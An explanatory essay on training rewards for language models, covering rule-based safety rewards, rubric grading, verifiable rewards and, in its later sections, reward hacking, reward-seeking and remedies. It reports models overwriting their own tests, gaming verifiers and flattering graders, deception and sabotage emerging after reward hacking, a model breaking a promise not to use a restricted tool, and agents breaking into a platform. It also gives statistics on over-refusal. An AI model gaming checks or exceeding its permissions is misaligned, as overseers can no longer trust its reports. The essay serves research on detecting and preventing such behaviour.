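A toxicity classifier such as Detoxify applies a fixed standard of what is objectionable, set by the people who labelled its training data. A company that changes what its chatbot should refuse therefore needs new labels and a new classifier. If a language model grades the replies against written instructions, the company can edit the instructions instead. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI turned a set of written rules into a training reward this way.

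Two earlier projects had also started from written rules. Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot, had an extra reward model that estimated whether a reply broke a given rule. This reward model learned from human labels, and the project collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced later that year, had a language model judge replies. The model revised its own replies to fit a list of principles, then used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and a reward model learned from those choices. Some of the principles are very general, such as choosing the less harmful reply, which leaves the model to decide what counts as harm.

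Mu and colleagues wanted narrower rules, such as "refusals should contain a short apology". They also wanted the grader to score replies during training, because a reward model that learns the rules from examples may learn them imperfectly.

### From rules to a reward

The team wrote a simplified behaviour policy, a set of rules for how the chatbot should respond to each type of request. It covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The chatbot should comply with harmless requests even on these topics, such as a request to classify a hateful text. It should answer a request for malware with a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If someone talks about suicide, it should give a soft refusal, acknowledging their feelings and gently encouraging them to seek help.

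Language models proved more accurate at answering narrow questions than at rating a reply against a long policy, so the team split the rules into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as that the reply contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it includes disallowed content. For each proposition, the team gives the grader a description of the rules and some worked examples, and the grader answers yes or no. The team uses the grader's probabilities for those two words to estimate whether the proposition is true. The grader was a model trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely.

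The propositions also define five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. To get the probability of a class, the team multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the results so that the five classes sum to one. A hard refusal has 15 proposition probabilities and 5 class probabilities, or 20 features in all. With φ for a feature and w for its weight, the reward is

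R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₂₀φ₂₀

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests among them.

The weights come from synthetic examples. The team had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, with particular faults on demand. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two bad ones and one reply that does what the user asked. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to label it. For each pair, the fitting program minimises

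max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. With so few weights, a laptop can do this in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per category turned out to be enough. The only hand-labelled data were 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the chatbot in training writes three replies. Reply A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Reply B is the same refusal followed by "Only a criminal would ask." Reply C is working malware. The probabilities and helpfulness scores below are invented, and the example includes only five of the propositions. It uses the class weights that the team chose by hand as an alternative to fitting them: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for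 disallowed.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Says it can't comply | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Judgmental | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Adds content beyond the refusal | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Most likely class | ideal (97%) | unacceptable (98%) | disallowed (over 99%) |
| Rule-based reward | 0.95 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
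| Helpfulness score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.15 | −0.23 | 1.50 |
| Total with weights ten times larger | 9.7 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

For reply A, the product for the ideal class is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 0.91. The products for unacceptable and disallowed are 0.02 and 0.01, and rescaling the three gives 97%, 2% and 1%.

With the original weights, the malware reply has the highest total because the helpfulness model gives complete answers high scores. Multiplying the weights by ten puts the replies in the right order. In this example, a factor of just over five would separate every pair by 1. The right factor depends on the helpfulness model's scale, so a developer who replaces that model needs to refit the weights. Because the features are probabilities, the rule-based part of the reward has an upper limit, unlike a reward based on log odds.

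### Safety and over-refusal

The team compared three large chatbots: one with only helpfulness training, one that also learned from human safety labels, and one trained with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. F1, which is 2ab/(a + b) for two percentages a and b, is low if either percentage is low.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
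|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead of 1.3 points over the helpful-only chatbot is only slightly larger than the margin of error, but these figures understate how unsafe that chatbot was. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. The published standard errors suggest that the first column covers all 353. If so, the helpful-only chatbot gave about 22 unsafe replies, equal to nearly a third of the number of requests it should have refused, and the rule-trained chatbot gave about ten.

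A separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users supports this reading. The grader found disallowed content in 31% of replies from the helpful-only chatbot, 4% from the rule-trained chatbot and 0.2% from the chatbot trained on human labels. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 14%, 5% and 1%. Human labels therefore produced the safest chatbot on every test, and the case for the rules depends on the harmless requests that this chatbot refused. F1 gives equal weight to unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests, which a developer worried about malware may not want.

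All three chatbots scored similarly on four tests of general ability. Mu and colleagues did not measure how varied the replies were, and the rules discourage variety in refusals. In examples printed in the paper, the rule-trained chatbot answers a request for malicious code and a request for a bomb with the same sentence.

### Why the human labels did worse

The first chatbot trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test. The main fault was in the choice of replies to label, although the labellers had months of experience and detailed instructions. They were supposed to collect four varied replies to each prompt, but only a third of the sets for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even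 though safety labels made up only 1% of its training comparisons.

The researchers repaired the data by inserting bad refusals from a list of about fifty. The chatbot in the table was trained using the repaired data, and it still refused 15% of harmless requests, including one for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

A grader that scores replies during training avoids this problem because it can mark the chatbot down whenever it refuses a harmless request, even if such refusals were rare in earlier data. The comparison therefore mostly shows what can go wrong when a reward model has to infer a rule from examples. It is weak evidence that language models judge replies better than people do.

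In one experiment, several labellers showed poor judgement by preferring replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. When instructions are incomplete, labellers rely on their own assumptions, and correcting the result can mean collecting the labels again. In the rule-based system, one proposition is that the reply provides resources such as links, and the rules for soft refusals penalize the reply if this is true. Once someone notices a problem, changing the rule takes an edit and a check against the hand-labelled replies.

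The two approaches also work together. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points in a smaller chatbot. Reducing the human data to 518 replies, the number the rule-based method used, made that chatbot slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal, although different people had labelled the two sets.

### Graders, weights and limits

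The grader's average accuracy on the hand-labelled replies rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest model to 68%, 75% and then 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Always giving the more common answer would score above 44%. Accuracy on individual questions did not always rise with size. The second-largest grader correctly judged whether a reply stated an inability to comply only 29% of the time, compared with 94% for the next smaller one. Even the largest was right only 83% of the time about whether a reply fully complied.

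Grader size made little difference to safety. Chatbots trained with small graders refused a lot, while those trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. Training on a higher share of prompts that call for refusal made the chatbot safer but less useful.

The next table shows what happened when the team removed or changed parts of the method, using a smaller chatbot. The last column is the share of hard refusals in the ideal style. (The paper's own table has the headings of the first two columns the wrong way round, judging by its text.)

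| Version | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Ideal refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Full method | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Imitation of ideal replies, no rule-based reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based reward, no imitation of ideal replies | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| No helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Hand-chosen weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
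| Hand-chosen weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The chatbot learned nothing lasting about style from imitation alone, and it learned little more with the hand-chosen weights because they were too small. Most of the versions trained with a rule-based reward differ mainly in how they trade off safety against usefulness.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective work such as essays, where explicit rules are difficult to write. They suggest using rules for requirements that are easy to check, such as a ban on slang, and human preferences for the rest. They also warn that moving judgement from people to a language model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

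### A rubric for every prompt

The same propositions can apply to every refusal, but an answer about anaemia and an answer about tax have little in common. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the idea by giving each prompt its own rubric. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader considers met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that also allows for faults:

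R = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the question is why haemoglobin falls in pregnancy. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, 3 for saying that a mild fall is normal, and 4 for not recommending iron injections without a blood test. An answer that only explains the change in plasma volume scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. A blank answer scores 4/12, or 0.33, because it doesn't recommend injections.

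Yes-or-no criteria limit the number of values the reward can take, which has some of the advantages of the coarser scores tried with reward models. But simply adding up the points lets a policy offset a serious fault with minor points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats critical violations, such as endless repetition or answering in the wrong language, separately. It also checks criteria with a program where possible, and shows the grader only the information each criterion requires, which leaves the policy less room to influence the verdict.

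### What policies do to rubrics

The rubric study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Three leading models from different companies formed a reference panel that was not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

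| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19–28%, no trend |

Agreement before training gave little warning of this problem. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria on the starting model's medical answers, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the new medical credits were wrong. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Once the easy improvements are gone, a growing share of the remaining ways to raise the score rely on the grader's mistakes.

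In about a third of the 53,447 cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong grader made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

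On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving.

The researchers found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric:

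Δ = average of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)] per token

Δ starts below zero and rises as the policy starts to write by default what it would write if shown the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A policy that can follow a rubric honestly apparently drifts away from doing so when it begins exploiting the grader. However, Δ can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only whether the policy follows the rubric it has.

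Bad rubrics also caused problems, even with a strong grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as the point about plasma volume. Under such criteria, adding a sentence can raise the score but never lower it, even if the sentence is false. The trained model's answers were longer and made more claims, and the judges without rubrics marked them down for accuracy, relevance and concision. Some criteria also rewarded safety advice, and a model can meet those by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor.

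The judges without rubrics are also language models, so their judgments are not conclusive. But the result resembles what happened with factuality rewards, where policies earned reward for true statements that nobody had asked for.

Other exploits target the grader more directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise alongside verbosity, and describes a testbed that deliberately biases graders to study how policies come to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy any criterion about organisation. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. However, a trick that works on the full rubric should still increase reward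 on average, because the criterion it satisfies remains in the rubric much of the time.

### Training for beneficial traits

Rubrics can also describe character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields. Each conversation was designed to test one trait and had its own criteria. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, the assistant should clearly withdraw the claim, invent no new citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check.

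Criteria of this type determined the reward. The main text doesn't name the grader that applied them or explain how the team combined them into one number, so it is hard to judge how exploitable the reward was. A control run shows that the criteria mattered. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model trained with the trait criteria improved on seven.

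The trait conversations made up 5% of the training mix. The comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it on standard tasks. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

Another model's trait conversations in training were all about health, yet it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one of these, which uses coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is good evidence against simple rubric exploitation, since a habit that scores well with a grader of medical advice would not obviously help on those coding tasks.

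Part of the improvement came from caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when the team compared only replies where neither model refused, the trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model may also have learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

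The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average health score from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14. Both improved about equally when told to act as a careful adviser. The team then trained models to give bad medical advice, and the trait-trained one kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects. The comparison model in that test had not been through reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the difference. OpenAI presents the traits as a starting point for research and leaves open which values AI systems should have.

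Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the study with open models. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they made their own. Their main run trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps with 512 answers per step. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful personas. Two newer models from other developers improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that these models had less room to improve and that the synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach them much. Until someone tests better data, the original result could still depend on the model or on details OpenAI has kept private.

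### A grader with no criteria

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a Qwen chat model with 2 billion parameters on its own ratings of its answers, without written criteria. Most of the 2,400 prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself, including its welfare. The model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and GRPO used that number as the reward to compare 16 answers to the same prompt. Zhong simply asked the model for a rating in half of the 60 runs, and in the other half told it that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

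Rating replies earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly reward high ratings. But the model's ratings were already high before training. In a test, it named a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. When most ratings are equal, the few differences between them determine the direction of training, and those differences may not reflect quality.

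All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but produced different personas. One run produced a Party loyalist, another a lover of the universe, and another strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, while the trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Answers within a run were largely consistent. Chance differences early in training probably determined which persona a run developed, and each update then changed both the model that wrote the answers and the model that rated them.

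One version learned to write "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", although the scale stopped at 9. The model reads its answer before rating it, so a claim of full marks in the answer can influence the rating. A developer cannot check a rating that has no stated meaning. Policies trained on rubrics also learn to praise their own answers, but a developer can compare the grader's verdicts with human labels, as Mu and colleagues did with their 518 replies.

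Many of the trained versions also said they had feelings or were conscious, which the untrained model always denied. Zhong found that many of them answered yes to almost any question, and calls the work a toy project in which most design choices are untested.

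## Solutions rewarded by answer checkers and unit tests

A program can check some mathematical answers and code exactly, whereas a grader has to judge whether an explanation is complete or a refusal is polite. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced the term "verifiable rewards" for scores from such checks with its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Researchers now call training with these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

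Lambert lists RLVR as one of three methods for making a pretrained model more useful, along with imitation and learning from human preferences (*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, but Ai2 has also released versions of its Olmo 3 model trained with RLVR on instruction following and general chat.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describes a model called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without imitating any worked solutions. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

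R = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the model wrote its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between two tags, but neither this reward nor the one for correctness depended on the content of the reasoning.

At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the solutions to the same question. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Training did not reward any of this directly, so these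 habits probably spread because they led to more correct answers.

The KL penalty did little to limit how far the model changed. Its weight was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer applied to earlier changes.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, DeepSeek trained the later R1 model with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, having found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

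R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a third reward:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct solution with 60% of its words in English gets 1.6 for accuracy and language together, and a wrong solution entirely in English gets 1. A wrong solution can never score higher than a correct one on these two rewards. But when all 16 solutions are correct and well formatted, only the language reward differs between them, so training still pushes the model towards a single language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the team kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

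*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR sets no limit on how far the language of the reasoning can drift from normal usage, while imitation does. It also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. The second proof doesn't establish how large the loss in reward has to be, and DeepSeek's was small.

### Pass@k and the dispute over narrowing

R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose fivefold, but a model can improve in this way without solving any new problems, just by solving more reliably the ones it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these two kinds of improvement using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s,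 then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the starting model can solve more of the test given enough attempts.

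Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every mathematics test, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. As one training run progressed, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The starting models already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did let it solve new problems.

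One likely cause is that training needs at least one success to reinforce. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, about 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing about that problem from those groups. Meanwhile, it keeps learning habits that suit easier problems.

With a large k, a model can also get credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain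 most of these successes. Other researchers have objected that counting only correct answers with valid reasoning, rather than all correct answers, can change the conclusion.

Other replies concern the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its starting abilities if it trains on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum. Starting with easier problems gives the model some successes to learn from before it trains on harder ones. Koller found that language drift arose specifically when models trained on tasks whose solutions nobody could elicit from the starting model, which implies that RLVR can teach something new. Scale may matter too. One of the coding models that Yue's team tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero, and the team suggests that longer training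 and tasks with many rounds of interaction might overcome the limit.

I think the evidence supports the claim that short training runs on ordinary problem sets narrow the range of solutions a model writes, but not that there is a general limit on what this training can teach. The narrowing matters less to someone who wants one answer and can't pick the correct one out of 128. Losing rare successes is more serious for developers, because later training can't reinforce a solution the model no longer writes.

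### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen mathematics models with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, including random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by an amount comparable to the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. Llama models and an earlier generation of Olmo hardly improved with the same rewards. The researchers suggest that training brought out abilities the Qwen models had learned in pretraining.

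The limit on how far each update can change a token's probability may explain how a random reward can raise accuracy. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the limit never stops increases, but it stops decreases at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random updates therefore favour whatever the model already does most often, and accuracy rises if its usual approach to mathematics is a good one. The constant reward in Choshen's translation experiment similarly sharpened the model without teaching it anything.

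Another possibility is that the Qwen models had seen some of the test problems during pretraining, and training only helped them recall the answers. Either way, a gain on a familiar test doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. A convincing experiment would include a run with random rewards, at least two families of models, and problems written after the models' pretraining. Chang's BLEU experiment included a run with random rewards, which did little, so the effect of random rewards seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

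### What an exact check leaves out

An answer checker gives the same score to every solution that ends correctly. As Wang and colleagues point out, a valid proof and an invented argument can therefore earn the same reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested Qwen models trained with RLVR on puzzles, measuring how much their reasoning affects the final answer and whether a separate checker could work out an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy improved with training, but neither measure reliably did. Adding both measures to the reward improved them without lowering accuracy, and a small amount of imitation training before RLVR also helped.

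*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found a similar gap on two problems with known best solutions: scheduling activities and finding the longest series of increasing numbers, not necessarily adjacent, in a list. Training raised the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb.

A check can also cover too few cases. Suppose a program must decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use only 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that accepts every year divisible by four would pass, although it gets 2100 wrong. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", that explained a set of examples. After RLVR, they listed the right direction for each train instead of giving a rule. The lists passed because the checker tested only whether the output gave the correct directions for those trains. Testing each answer on trains that the model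 hasn't seen would expose the lists.

Strict matching has the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "one half" instead of 0.5. Developers sometimes use a language model to compare the answers instead, but this reintroduces the errors of a learned grader. Such checkers have accepted answers consisting of only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Even fairly rare errors of this kind are dangerous because empty answers are so easy to write. If a policy solves 10% of the problems and the checker accepts 30% of blank answers, submitting blank answers receives three times as much reward as trying to solve the problems. A program that rejects blank and malformed answers before the language model sees them would prevent the simplest form of this exploit.

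### Learning to cheat on tests

*Steering RL Training* measures how quickly a model learns to exploit a flaw in its tests. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. A deliberate flaw let the model's code replace the function that tested it. The prompt named that function but didn't mention that the code could replace it.

Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in only 0.09% of its solutions. In every run without a remedy, it found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end, 79% of its solutions passed only its own version of the tests. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway. Its methods included skipping the checks and writing incorrect tests that matched its output. To make sure it hadn't just memorised the function's name, the researchers used different names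 in the final evaluation.

The rate depends heavily on the set-up. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of flaw. Qwen models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily to exploiting flaws in new problems. In the first experiment, a single trick worked on every problem, so each success reinforced the same behaviour. With 26 types of flaw, the successes have less in common, so a model has to learn something more general to benefit from all of them.

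### Misalignment after reward hacking

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported an experiment at Anthropic that used some of the company's real training tasks. They taught a pretrained model about ways to exploit such tasks, through prompts or specially written documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model learned to exploit the tasks, and it also developed bad behaviors that nobody had rewarded, including deception and attempted sabotage.

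The experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to use the exploits, but not how often a model would discover them, because the team first told the model about them. One explanation for the results is that the training separates what gets a high score from what the developers want, and the model learns to pursue a high score at the expense of what the developers want.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced the result on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found the most extreme examples of misalignment when a prompt told the model about the exploits, but some models that had learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. They also saw more misalignment in runs where the model reasoned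 openly about the exploit.

### Reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a behavior, while reward-seeking is a motive, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. This model behaves well, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking. A simple game-playing program can also reward hack without being reward-seeking, by exploiting a flaw in its score without having any concept of a score.

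Good behaviour under supervision can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

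gap = share using comprehensions in the first copy − share using comprehensions in the second

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader's preferences and negative when it follows the users'. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so they give the copies no AI behaviour to imitate.

The documents need two opposing parties because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. In early trials, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions. To check the final method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the model had been trained to please.

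The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the later versions probably weren't just better at learning from documents.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. This time, the documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

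| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. The main difference is that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is reassuring only as long as the model thinks a grader is watching.

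Training a model to exploit tests also increased reward-seeking. On the comprehension task, it raised the average gap for GPT-OSS-120B from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that the gap changed far less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had also picked up test exploitation less strongly.

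The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and the trend varied between evaluations. The team also can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party. vigji tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), but it did not appear.

The two results may both be right. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training favours reward-seeking. A trick that suits one kind of task is enough when all the tasks are alike, but working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. If o3 trained on a wider range of tasks than Olmo, its training would have favoured reward-seeking more. RLVR still affects Olmo. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training, and the later one mentions roughly twice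 as often that it is being tested. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without acting to please whoever set it.

Newer models also show signs of reward-seeking outside such experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Meinke sees this as reward-seeking, since their training had surely never rewarded them for breaking into it. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, which fits Meinke's interpretation.

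### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to fix the tests. *Steering RL Training* removed the flaw from its environment, and the trained model almost never tried to cheat, even on later problems that had the flaw. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about, so the paper also tested ways to train safely in the flawed environment. A detector examined each solution, and the training program either penalised the flagged ones or left them out of the update.

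| Training | Solutions that exploited the flaw |
|---|---|
| Flaw present, no remedy | 79% |
| Flaw removed | about 0% |
| Perfect detector, penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect detector, flagged solutions left out | 0.9% |
| Detector with 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% |
| Detector reading the model's internal activity, penalty | 0% |

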